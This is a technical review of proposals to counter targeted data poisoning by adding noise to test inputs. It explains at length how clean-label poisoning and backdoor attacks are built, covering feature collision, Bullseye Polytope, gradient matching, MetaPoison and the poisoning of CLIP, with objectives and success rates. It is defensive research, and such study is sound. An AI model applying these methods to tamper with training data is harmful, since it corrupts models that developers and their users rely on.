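# Perturbing Test Inputs to Defend Against Poisoned Training Data

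## The proposal and the attacks it is meant to counter

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Developers who gather their data from the open web run this risk, because anyone who can publish an image or a sentence may end up contributing to the training set. In the narrowest kind of attack, the attacker wants the model to give one particular photograph one particular false label and otherwise work normally. A defence that researchers suggested in 2025 would leave the poisoned model unchanged and add noise to the photograph before the model classifies it.

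Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that a few poisoned images can make a model misclassify a chosen photograph. They worked with CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images to match pictures with text and can then sort pictures into classes that the user describes in words. In each trial, they picked a random photograph and a false label for it, such as "basketball", then added copies of the photograph to the training data with captions that fitted the false label. With three copies among 3 million images, the trained model chose that label, out of 1,000 possible ones, about 40% of the time. The poisoned models showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy on other images.

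A person who looked at those copies would notice the absurd captions. Much of the research therefore concerns clean-label poisoning, a stealthier attack that alters training images only slightly and leaves their correct labels in place. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker of this kind whose poison budget, the share of the training set under the attacker's control, is typically 1%. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 50,000 training examples in ten classes, that means adding noise too faint for a person to see to 500 images. A model trained on the poisoned set can then classify an unaltered image of an aeroplane as a bird.

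### Kinds of poisoning

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguish three kinds of poisoning, using a road-sign classifier as an example. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the classifier makes errors broadly, such as classifying stop signs in general as speed limits. In targeted poisoning, the attacker causes the classifier to misclassify one particular stop sign while classifying the rest correctly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a secret pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and labels them "speed limit". The trained classifier then classifies any stop sign with that pattern as a speed limit.

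The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that routine monitoring of a model's accuracy usually reveals indiscriminate poisoning, which it calls availability poisoning. Targeted poisoning does not show up this way. A recent example comes from *tabular foundation models*, which read a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row without separate training on that table. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in both models tested, one forged copy of the target row with the wrong label flipped most of the predictions that had been correct. The same copy with the true label flipped almost none, so the false label caused the flips, not the duplication. Performance on the remaining rows barely changed.

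The difference between backdoors and targeted poisoning matters a great deal to a defender who works on the input. A backdoor attacker has to alter the input at test time, so the attack fails if the defender can find and remove the trigger. The target input in targeted poisoning, usually written x_t, contains no trigger, and the picture of the aeroplane is an ordinary one. *Purification*, which means transforming an input to remove malicious content while keeping its meaning, has nothing to remove, because the fault lies entirely in how the model responds.

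### Adversarial examples

The noise in the proposed defence comes from a different branch of research, the study of adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has changed slightly at test time so that a model misclassifies them. The field grew rapidly in the 2010s, after researchers discovered that changes invisible to people could make the best image classifiers fail. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) contrasts adversarial examples, which perturb the test input without changing the training data or the model, with poisoning, which perturbs the training data to change the model but leaves the test input alone.

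| Attack | What the attacker changes in training | What the attacker changes at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Training examples, their labels, or both | Nothing | Errors on many inputs |
| Targeted poisoning | A small share of the examples, often imperceptibly | Nothing | One chosen input receives the attacker's label |
| Backdoor attack | Some examples, which receive the trigger | The input, which receives the trigger | Any input with the trigger receives the attacker's label |
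| Adversarial example | Nothing | The input, slightly | That input receives a wrong label |

NIST considers defending against adversarial examples without losing accuracy an open problem, and researchers have broken a long series of defences. Making adversarial examples is much easier, and the proposal would have the defender use the attacker's methods for making them.

### What Xu and colleagues proposed

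Xu and colleagues mainly study how to predict which test inputs an attacker could easily poison. They mention the defence only in their list of future work. The list moved from the conclusion of the first version, from September 2025, to an appendix in the September 2026 revision, retitled *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, with hardly any change in wording. They suggest that defenders could optimise test samples and might, for example, "apply carefully crafted adversarial noise to test data", much as in work on adversarial examples.

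That single sentence is the whole proposal, with no algorithm or experiment. Xu and colleagues do not say what the defender should optimise the noise for, how strong the noise may be, or how much of the model the defender must be able to see. As of early December 2026, no later paper appears to have carried out the idea.

Cinà and colleagues had come close to this proposal. They reviewed defences that act on test inputs and found that researchers had tried them only against backdoors with triggers. They thought that two of the strategies might also detect targeted poisoning. One compares the answers of several models, and the other checks whether a model's answer stays the same when, for instance, the defender adds noise to the input. They reasoned that targeted poisoning leads to "locally implausible behavior", meaning that the model is wrong about the target input and presumably right about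 similar inputs nearby. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, still describe test-time defences as ways to detect or mitigate triggered behaviour.

If the error is that local, a small perturbation might move the input out of the affected region. Cinà and colleagues' criticism of how researchers test targeted attacks offers some support for this. The attacker typically optimises the poisoned data for one exact image and then measures success on the same image, so it is unclear whether the attack would survive even a minor variation, such as different lighting. This gap in the evidence does not prove that the attacks are fragile, and an attacker who expects variation can optimise the poisons over a set of similar images, as some attacks in the survey do.

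The CLIP experiments also give a reason to doubt the defence. Automatic filters often delete duplicate images from web data, but Carlini and Terzis point out that an attacker can evade them by adding tiny random noise to each copy of the photograph, and that the attack works just as well. A model that learns a false label from the noisy copies and applies it to the clean original has extended that label to at least a small neighbourhood of similar images. If the defender added random noise of the same strength at test time, the photograph would probably stay in that neighbourhood and keep its false label. The perturbation would have to be stronger or better aimed.

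Adding noise during training has already helped against poisoning. In 2018 Koh, Steinhardt and Liang wrote that adversarial training, a standard defence that mixes adversarial examples into the training data, had no counterpart for poisoning. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) then built one in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, creating poisons during training and inserting them into the batches to make the network less sensitive to real ones. The new proposal most resembles the method of Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*. They optimise noise for the training examples, making it as strong as possible without hurting the model's performance, and add a random component. This is meant to smooth out the sharp regions that poisons create in the model's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and they report that it stops several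 of the strongest targeted attacks. Both methods act while the model is still learning, so their success is weak evidence about whether noise would work at test time, when the model has already learned from the poison.

### What a perturbation could achieve

A *test-time perturbation defence* is any defence that changes the input, not the model, before a prediction. Xu and colleagues do not specify what theirs should accomplish, and the possible aims differ in difficulty and value. Here f is the poisoned model, r is the perturbation, y_t is the true label of the target input, and y_p is the poison class, the wrong label that the attacker wants.

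The most ambitious aim is to restore the correct label, so that f(x_t + r) = y_t. Researchers have pursued this aim against adversarial examples. *FPT-Noise* (2025) is one of a family of "counterattacks" that add noise to a manipulated input to recover the correct label. In that setting, however, the defender is undoing a change that an attacker made to the input.

A defender could settle for preventing the attacker's label, so that f(x_t + r) is anything but y_p. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the model outputs y_p, not whenever it misclassifies the input. If the attacker wants an aeroplane classified as a bird and the model outputs "ship", the attack has failed, although the user still has a wrong answer. In a task with ten classes, eight wrong labels would count as a success for the defence. Sometimes this is good enough. An intruder who has poisoned a face-recognition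 system to pass as a particular employee gains nothing if the noise makes the system identify him as a stranger. But a car that takes a stop sign for a parking sign instead of a speed limit sign is no safer. A low attack success rate (the share of attacks after which the model gives the attacker's chosen label) can therefore make a defence look better than it is, except when there are only two classes, because any label other than the attacker's is then correct.

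The remaining possibility is to flag the input as suspicious. The defender compares the model's answers with and without noise and, if they disagree too much or too little, withholds the prediction or passes the case to a person. Defences against backdoors already work this way. *MedFedPure* (2025) cites STRIP, which perturbs each incoming sample and checks how consistent the predictions remain. Wang and Luan explain that a trigger can be detected because the prediction stays unusually stable under perturbation. But if Cinà and colleagues are right about local implausibility, the prediction for a target input in targeted poisoning should be unusually *unstable*, and a detector built for triggers would miss it.

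Detection produces false alarms. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) examines a counterattack that first uses weak noise to decide whether an image looks adversarial. The check wrongly flagged clean images, and accuracy on clean images averaged 61.7% over eight datasets. A check with stronger noise raised it to 73.2% and kept the accuracy on adversarial images. False alarms are a greater problem in targeted poisoning, because the target may be one input among thousands. If one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is the target, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean images raises about 100 false alarms for at most one true one. Correcting labels also affects clean images. A defender who doesn't know which input is the target must add noise to all of them, and some clean images will then receive wrong labels that they would not otherwise have had.

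### Why a defender might act at test time

Retraining is the more thorough remedy. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a paper on poisoned text-summarisation models, treats retraining from scratch without the poisoned samples as the upper bound on recovery, though it takes much more computation. Retraining requires the training data, a way to find the poisoned samples, and the money to train again, and users of other people's models often have none of these. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, observe that because training on large datasets is expensive, developers train a model once and others reuse it many times. NIST describes cloud services that return predictions without any information about how the provider trained the model. Cinà and colleagues conclude that users of such a service may have no way to repair the model, which leaves treating the test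 inputs as the only form of sanitisation. Even access to the training data does not guarantee a cure. Wang and Luan judge that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks.

Some recent work is designed for this constrained defender but helps only against attacks that use triggers. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) assumes a defender who cannot retrain the model and does not know which training samples the attacker poisoned. The method filters the activity in the model's final layer. To set up the filter, the defender needs a few samples that carry the attacker's triggers, and no such samples exist in targeted poisoning.

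How much access the defender has also determines which kind of noise is practical. To use random noise, the defender only needs to submit inputs and read the answers. Optimised noise is easiest to compute from the model's weights, and without them the defender must find a good direction through repeated queries. NIST reports that recent attacks that rely only on queries typically need fewer than 1,000 of them. A defender might accept a similar number of queries for a single high-stakes decision, but is unlikely to accept it for every image a busy service handles. Optimised noise would suit someone who has a model's weights but not its training data. Xu and colleagues say this is very common among users of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks.

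## How targeted poisoning changes the label of one input

Noise at test time can help only if it moves the target input out of the region where the poisoned model predicts the attacker's label. The amount of noise needed depends on how the poison changed the model, and attackers have found several ways to change it.

### The two-level problem

Xu and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

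choose D_p to minimise ℓ(x_t, y_p; w*), where w* minimises ℓ(D_tr; w)

Here D_p is the set of poisoned examples, D_tr is the full training set that contains them, and w are the model's weights. The loss ℓ is small when a model with weights w assigns the given labels. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, which produces the weights w*. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for poisons that make the model with weights w* assign the poison class y_p to the target input x_t. In a clean-label attack, the pair (x_t, y_p) never appears in the training data.

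Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network. To decide how to adjust one pixel of one poison, the attacker would have to know how the adjustment changes the outcome of the whole training run. Cinà and colleagues note that the standard calculation requires inverting a matrix, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of weights, and modern models have millions of weights. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) point out in *MetaPoison* that the attacker also doesn't know the victim's starting weights or the order of the training examples, because both are random, and that poisons tuned to a single network fail to steer a freshly initialised one. Most targeted poisoning methods have been shortcuts around these difficulties.

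### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided the inner problem by attacking models that the victim retrains only in part. An image classifier has a *feature extractor*, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which divides the space of possible features into classes. In *transfer learning*, a developer reuses an extractor that someone else has trained, often freezing it and training only a new final layer. If the extractor is frozen, an attacker who knows it also knows in advance where every image will lie in feature space.

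The attacker starts with an ordinary image b from the poison class and computes a poison p:

p = the image x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The function φ is the feature extractor. The first term moves the poison's features towards those of the target, the second keeps its pixels close to b, and β sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates between a step that reduces the feature distance and a step that moves the pixels back towards b. If b shows a dog and the target shows a fish, the poison looks like a dog, so a person labels it "dog", but its features are almost those of the fish. When the victim trains the final layer, the boundary between the classes has to shift to put the poison on the dog side. The fish lies next to the poison in feature space, so it ends up on the dog side too.

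When the feature extractor was frozen, Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poison to change the label of an image. They attacked each of 1,099 test images of dogs and fish in turn and succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. The task was unusually easy to attack because the final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801), so it could fit any poison perfectly.

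The same attack failed with a single poison when the victim retrained all the layers. Retraining changed the early layers, which moved the poison's features back among those of its own class and left the target's where they were. To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons made from different images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. About 60% of attacks meant to get a bird labeled as a dog then succeeded. This time the retrained extractor placed the target among the images of the wrong class, and the boundary hardly moved.

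This attack works because small changes to an image's pixels can move its features a long way. The target's features can be moved in the same way, so a defender who has the model's weights could, in principle, push the target away from the poison with the method that the attacker used to bring the poison to the target. The defender would still have to choose a direction without knowing the true label. Defense looks harder after full retraining, because the extractor has then learned to associate features of the target with the wrong class, and the noise would have to disrupt those features.

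### Bullseye Polytope

Feature collision tends to fail when the attacker does not know the victim's feature extractor, because two images that coincide in one feature space may lie far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) introduces Convex Polytope, an attack designed to work on unknown models by surrounding the target with several poisons. If a linear classifier, such as the final layer, gives all the poisons the same label, it gives that label to every point in their *convex hull*, the region made up of all their weighted averages. The attacker computes the poisons on a collection of substitute models and hopes that the target also falls inside the hull, or "attack zone", in the victim's feature space.

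Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this optimisation has no reason to continue once the target has crossed into the hull. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a slight difference between models can put it outside again. Their attack aims for the centre. For k poisons p_1 to p_k and substitute extractors φ_i, it minimises the sum over all the substitutes of

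‖φ_i(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ_i(p_j)‖² / ‖φ_i(x_t)‖²

while keeping every poison close to its original image. The sum is zero when the target's features equal the plain average of the poisons' features in every substitute model. Fixing equal weights also removes the slowest step of the earlier attack, and the time for 4,000 iterations fell from 1,002 minutes to 47. When the victim retrained the whole network, success rates rose by about 18 percentage points on average, and by about 27 with an additional averaging technique. To check that centring was responsible, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal weights. Success generally fell as the weights became more uneven and the target moved towards the edge.

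This margin is meant to absorb differences between models, but it probably absorbs some input noise too, since noise also shifts the features. A defender should therefore expect noise to be less likely to change the label of a well-centred target than of one near the edge.

Clean training images limit the reach of the poisons' influence. Attacks failed mainly because the victim's training data contained images of the true class very close to the target, which kept it correctly classified. Doubling the number of poisons from five to ten raised the success rate from 42.5% to 57.75%, but allowing larger changes to each poison soon stopped helping. The target's label thus depends on the relative influence of nearby poisons and correctly labelled images. Some targets have no correctly labelled neighbours because they belong to none of the classes in the training set, as when an attacker wants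 a face-recognition system to accept a stranger. Perturbing such an input cannot restore its correct label, because the model has no such label, so the defender could only hope to prevent the attacker's label or flag the input.

### Gradient matching

Targeted poisoning is harder when the victim trains a model from scratch, because the feature space keeps changing during training. In a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, feature collision and both polytope attacks succeeded in less than 3% of trials in this setting.

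*MetaPoison* returned to the two-level problem and solved it approximately. Its algorithm simulates two training steps, measures how the current poisons would affect the loss for (x_t, y_p), and adjusts their pixels accordingly. To keep the poisons from depending on one network, Huang and colleagues averaged the adjustment over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted networks from new random weights. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor. The poisons also worked on models trained by Google's commercial AutoML service, even though the attackers could not see the models' internals.

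Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a more scalable shortcut. During training, each example produces a *gradient*, which indicates how the weights should change to fit that example better. The attacker would like the victim to take training steps on the pair (x_t, y_p) but cannot put that pair into the data. Gradient matching gives the poisons the same effect. The attacker first computes the gradient that the forbidden pair would produce, then adjusts the pixels of the poisons until their average gradient points in nearly the same direction:

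∇ℓ(x_t, y_p; w) ≈ average over the poisons of ∇ℓ(p_i, y_i; w)

Each poison p_i keeps its correct label y_i. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attack aligns the gradient of the loss on the poisons with the gradient of the loss for giving the target the wrong label. It minimises one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero when they point in the same direction. When the victim's training lowers the first loss, it then also lowers the second. This attack was the first to cause targeted misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset.

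In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it succeeded in 32%, and Bullseye Polytope, which was not designed for this setting, succeeded in 44%. Feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching remain standard test cases. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) used all three to evaluate a method for finding poisons in training data.

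### How far the wrong label extends

Han and colleagues contrast the single point that a targeted attack controls with the whole region of input space that a backdoor controls. This describes the attacker's aim well, but the affected area cannot literally be a point. A typical neural network's scores for the classes vary continuously with the pixels, so if y_p has the highest score at x_t, it also has the highest score for every image close enough to x_t. The defence depends on how close is close enough. In symbols, the relevant quantity is

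ρ = the smallest ‖r‖ for which f(x_t + r) ≠ y_p

where f is the poisoned model and r is the noise. If ρ is much smaller than the amount of noise that ordinary images tolerate, a defender has room to work. If it is as large or larger, noise strong enough to free the target will also change the labels of many clean images.

Cinà and colleagues doubt that attacks tuned to one exact image, such as *Poison Frogs* and *Witches' Brew*, would survive even different lighting. Their doubt suggests that ρ may be small. Some older attacks optimised the poisons on one set of samples and measured the damage on another, which makes high success rates harder to reach.

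Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attack on changes in viewing angle, which alter an image much more than a shift in lighting. They used photographs of 20 cars, taken every three to four degrees as each car turned through a full circle, and kept the 14 cars that clean models recognised with more than 90% accuracy. The attack aimed to make the victim's model label a car as a frog. Without poisoning, the models' mistakes on these pictures were mostly "ship", so a "frog" label is good evidence that the poison worked. With a frozen extractor and poisons made from one photograph of a car, the attack succeeded on about a third of the views that the attacker had not used. Making the same number of poisons from five photographs spaced around the circle raised the success rate on unseen views to 49.56%.

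The gain from using several photographs supports Cinà and colleagues, because it shows that an attack on one image is partly tuned to that image. But attacks still succeeded a third of the time after the car was turned, which changes almost every pixel by much more than faint noise would. That rate averages over all attacks, presumably including some that failed even on the original photograph, so the wrong label probably persisted more often among the attacks that had worked.

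The car experiment does not show that noise would fail, for two reasons. First, the extractor was frozen and had already learned to give similar features to different views of a car, so an error on one view would spread to others. The mislabelled region may have a different shape when the victim trains from scratch. Second, robustness to rotation does not imply robustness to optimised noise. A clean classifier may recognise a car from every angle and still fail after a small adversarial change, and a poisoned classifier that labels the car a frog from many angles could be just as vulnerable. Carlini and Terzis's attack with noisy copies of a photograph is a more direct reason to doubt that weak random noise is enough.

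Liu and colleagues report that poisons are highly sensitive to small perturbations, and that a model's output varies strongly in the neighbourhood of a poisoned image. A poison has to match a particular gradient or set of features, and a slight change to its pixels spoils the match. This finding is about training images, so it does not settle whether perturbing test inputs works as a defence. At test time the defender can only change x_t, whose pixels nobody has optimised.

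A researcher could measure ρ more directly by adding increasingly strong noise to successfully poisoned targets and recording when each label changes and what it changes to. No published study appears to report this measurement for the standard attacks.

### Which inputs are easiest to poison

The size of the mislabelled region may also differ greatly between targets, just as the attacks' success does. Xu and colleagues applied gradient matching to the first 100 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set, using each of the nine other classes as the poison class. They repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times with a poison budget of 1%. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The average is far above the benchmark's 26%, probably in part because their attacker knows the victim's architecture and training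 procedure, whereas the benchmark averages over several architectures and gives the attacker only one model.

To predict which targets are vulnerable without attacking them, Xu and colleagues define *ergodic prediction accuracy*, or EPA. They train M models on clean data from different random starting weights, record each model's prediction for x_t after each of N passes through the data, and compute the share of correct predictions:

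EPA = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n 1[f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t]

The bracketed term is 1 when model m gives the true label y_t after pass n, and 0 otherwise. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 models and 40 passes, so each image's score summarises 4,000 predictions. An image with a score near 1 is easy to classify and, they hypothesise, hard to poison. A variant, the dominant prediction score, counts the most frequent label instead of the true one, so it can score images without known labels.

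A separate experiment tested the hypothesis with 72,000 attack runs. It covered the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each of the ten classes, all nine poison classes for each image, and eight random initialisations. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.83% on the low-scoring ones. More poison did not remove the difference. In a smaller test, raising the poison budget from 1% to 5% increased success on the hardest targets only from 63.8% to 72.5%, while attacks on the easiest succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%.

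A finished model's confidence cannot replace this record of training as a measure of how vulnerable an input is. Xu and colleagues compared images of planes with very high EPA to images of planes with somewhat lower EPA on which the model was still almost certain of the correct label. Average confidence was above 99.8% in both groups, but attacks that aimed at the label "bird" succeeded 46.8% of the time in the high-EPA group and 90.5% of the time in the lower-EPA group.

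EPA separates the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope the correlation was −0.511. The first correlation is too weak to guide decisions about individual images, though Xu and colleagues treat both as confirmation.

Low-scoring targets are also a problem for the proposed defence. One car that Xu and colleagues show has an EPA of 0.0275, so clean models almost never recognise it as a car. If an attacker targets such an image and noise removes the attacker's label, the model will probably give another wrong answer. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and poison class, a clean model already gave the attacker's label, so no poison was needed. Xu and colleagues excluded these pairs from their later analysis but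 do not mention excluding them from the comparison of high and low EPA. The success rates for easy targets may therefore include some errors that the poison did not cause.

The expected relationship held in a CIFAR-10 experiment but not on TinyImageNet. The table gives the success rate of gradient matching in both cases for targets with high, middle and low EPA.

| Dataset and poison class | High EPA | Middle EPA | Low EPA |
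|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "bird" | 22% | 78% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, class 1 | 66% | 84% | 25% |
| TinyImageNet, class 2 | 78% | 94% | 53% |

On TinyImageNet, the images that were easiest to poison according to their EPA scores turned out to be the hardest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since the dataset has only 500 training images per class and predictions during training are erratic. They also computed the scores from eight models instead of 100, which made the scores less precise. A defender whose dataset has many classes and little data per class cannot yet rely on EPA to decide which inputs need protection.

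### Distance in weights and distance in pixels

EPA ignores the poison class, although the same plane may be easy to turn into a bird and hard to turn into a truck. Xu and colleagues therefore add two measures that depend on y_p. The *poisoning distance* δ starts from a clean model with weights w_c and takes one training step towards giving x_t the poison class. It is the smallest step size that changes the label:

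δ = min{η > 0 : f(x_t; w_c − η·g) = y_p}

where g is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the loss for (x_t, y_p). A binary search finds δ without any attack, and computing it for all nine poison classes takes 1.3 seconds per image.

The other measure, the *budget lower bound* τ, takes the weights w_p that this step produces and asks how much poison it would take for training to end there. At w_p, the clean data still pull the weights elsewhere, and the poisons have to cancel that pull. An earlier theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu turns this into a minimum share of the training set:

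τ = max{⟨w_p, g(D_c)⟩ / C, 0}

Here g(D_c) is the average gradient of the clean training data at w_p, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and C depends only on the number of classes. The theorem gives a necessary condition, so a budget above τ does not guarantee success. Lu and colleagues proved it for linear models with two classes, and Xu and colleagues apply a general form of it to neural networks.

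For each true class in CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues compared the poison class that was hardest to induce with the one that was easiest. Each of the two measures was larger for the harder poison class in eight of the ten true classes, and both were larger in seven. For horses, both were smaller. For planes, the average δ was 0.119 for the poison class where attacks succeeded 57% of the time and 0.105 for the one where they succeeded 74% of the time. The individual values vary so widely that the two groups overlap heavily.

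The name "poisoning distance" can mislead, because the distance measures a change to the weights, whereas the defence changes the input. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x, the smallest change to the weights that flips its answer has length |w·x|/‖x‖, and the smallest change to the input that does so has length |w·x|/‖w‖. Doubling every number in x leaves the first distance the same and doubles the second. Two targets can therefore be equally easy to poison but need very different amounts of noise to restore their correct labels. In a deep network the two distances are even less directly related, because each depends on a different set of gradients.

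The two quantities also describe different models. Poisoning distance measures how far a clean model is from giving the input the attacker's label, while a defender at test time has a poisoned model and needs to know how far the input is from losing that label. Poisoning may leave an image just past the decision boundary, where it might be easy to bring back, or far past it, and δ cannot distinguish these cases. The defender also cannot compute δ as Xu and colleagues intend without a clean model, and anyone who has a clean model can use it to classify the image.

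## Choosing a perturbation when the true label is unknown

To turn Xu and colleagues' suggestion into an algorithm, a defender has to decide what to optimise the noise for. Adversarial examples are the obvious starting point, but the people who make them know the input's true label, which the defender does not.

### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss of the deployed model on input x when y is taken as the right answer. An attacker who wants to make an adversarial example from an image x with true label y solves this problem:

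choose δ to maximise ℓ(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the noise and ε limits its strength. The attacker usually finds δ in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes how the loss depends on every pixel, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims the noise if it exceeds ε.

A defender who wants to restore the correct label of a poisoned target would solve the reverse problem:

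choose r to minimise ℓ(x_t + r, y_t), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

The same steps would work with the sign changed, except that the formula contains y_t, the label the defender is trying to find. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, give this as the reason a defender cannot simply minimise what the attacker maximises. Attackers rarely have this problem, because someone who picks a photograph of an aeroplane knows what it shows. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, say that, as far as they know, all the attacks they review assume that the attacker has the label in advance.

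Guessing the label does not help, because ordinary networks are so sensitive to optimised noise that a defender with the weights can usually find a small r that produces whatever label he guessed. He could usually get either "plane" or "truck" from the same image, so getting the guessed label is not evidence that the guess was right. Liu and colleagues do not face this problem with their training-time noise, since every training example comes with a label, and in a clean-label attack those labels are correct.

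### Three objectives that do without the label

The defender does know the model's current prediction, ŷ = f(x). One possible objective is to make the model more confident in it:

choose r to minimise ℓ(x + r, ŷ)

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, built a defence against adversarial examples on this objective. They start with no noise and take two steps that lower the loss for ŷ. They point out that any image the model classifies correctly stays correct, because the noise only strengthens the top prediction. For the same reason, any image the model misclassifies stays wrong. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, conclude that the defended classifier has the same decision boundary as the original, apart from rare numerical errors. The added confidence can still hinder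 an attacker who searches for adversarial noise by watching the model's scores. In targeted poisoning, the attacker does no such search at test time, so the objective has no use there.

The opposite choice is to push the input away from the current prediction:

choose r to maximise ℓ(x + r, ŷ), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Perturbing the input away from the predicted label ŷ looks more promising. If the poisoning worked, ŷ is the poison class y_p, so the defender moves away from the attacker's label without having to know what it is. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applies this idea to adversarial examples. When an attack has just pushed an image of class A across the boundary into class B, a second attack against label B will probably push it back into A. With a poisoned target, training moved the boundary while the image stayed where it was, so the shortest way out of the wrong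 region may not lead to the right one. Another drawback is that pushing away from ŷ is an adversarial attack when the model classifies the image correctly.

The remaining option is a loss L that contains no class label at all:

choose r to minimise L(x + r), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Mao and colleagues use a *contrastive* loss, which measures whether a network recognises altered versions of one image as belonging together. They crop and recolour the input at random several times, compute features z for each version, and do the same for some unrelated images. The loss is

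L(x) = −average of log [ exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

The average is over pairs i, j of versions of the same input, k runs over all versions, including those of unrelated images, cos is the cosine similarity, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when versions of the input resemble each other more than they resemble other images. Mao and colleagues found that adversarial noise raises this loss even though the attacker did not try to raise it, and their defence searches for noise that lowers it again.

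Other defences in Croce and colleagues' study are similar. One minimises the difference between the model's outputs for two altered versions of the input. Another trains a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones, then adjusts the input until that network classifies it as clean.

These losses all depend on traces that an attacker left in the input, and a poisoned target has none. Its contrastive loss might still be unusual, because Mao and colleagues compute z from the classifier's internal features, and poisoning can distort the target's features. It is not known whether it distorts them enough to raise the loss, but a simple experiment could test this.

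Wu and colleagues need no extra network. They raise the loss for all C classes at once:

choose r to maximise Σ_c ℓ(x + r, c), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Wu and colleagues designed this method for adversarially trained models. In these models, the true class's score tends to change more slowly than the false classes' scores as the pixels change, so an attack on every class damages the false classes' scores most. They say that the method makes predictions worse when the true class's score changes faster.

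Poisoning may reverse this condition. Adversarial training protects the true class because the model is trained on perturbed images with their true labels. Gradient matching imitates training on the target with the *wrong* label, so any protection the training gives near x_t may go to y_p instead. This is an inference from how the attack works, and nobody appears to have measured it.

The objective has a further weakness with two classes. If s is the difference between the two scores, the losses sum to log(2 + eˢ + e⁻ˢ), which is smallest at s = 0 and grows in both directions. Small uphill steps therefore always increase the lead of the class that is already ahead, as Alfarra and colleagues' objective does. Wu and colleagues' own two-class illustration avoids this result because it adds the slopes of the raw scores rather than those of the losses.

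### A two-dimensional example

In a small invented example of the problem, each input has two numbers, x1 and x2, and belongs to class A or class B. A positive score means a prediction of A.

clean classifier: x1 − 1

poisoned classifier: x1 − x2 − 1.5

The attacker's target is the point (2, 1). Its clean score is 1, so it belongs to A, but its poisoned score is −0.5, so the poisoned classifier puts it in B. By the earlier rule for linear classifiers, the shift needed to change a point's label is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is √2 here. The target therefore needs a shift of 0.5/√2, or about 0.354.

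| Point | True class | Poisoned score | Poisoned label | Shift that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the target | A | −0.5 | B, wrong | 0.354 |
| (0.8, −0.3) | B | −0.4 | B, right | 0.283 |
| (0.9, −0.1) | B | −0.5 | B, right | 0.354 |

If the defender shifts the target by 0.354 to raise the model's confidence, the target's score goes from −0.5 to −1, further into the wrong class. A shift of the same size away from the prediction moves the target to (2.25, 0.75), which is just far enough to reach the boundary, and the target is correctly classified as A.

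But the same rule applies to every other input. The point (0.8, −0.3) belongs to B, and the poisoned classifier labels it correctly. A shift of only 0.283 changes its label to A, so the budget that corrects the target makes this point wrong. Lowering the budget to 0.3 is worse, because this point still flips and the target no longer does. In the earlier notation for the size of the mislabelled region, ρ is larger for the target than for an ordinary input nearby.

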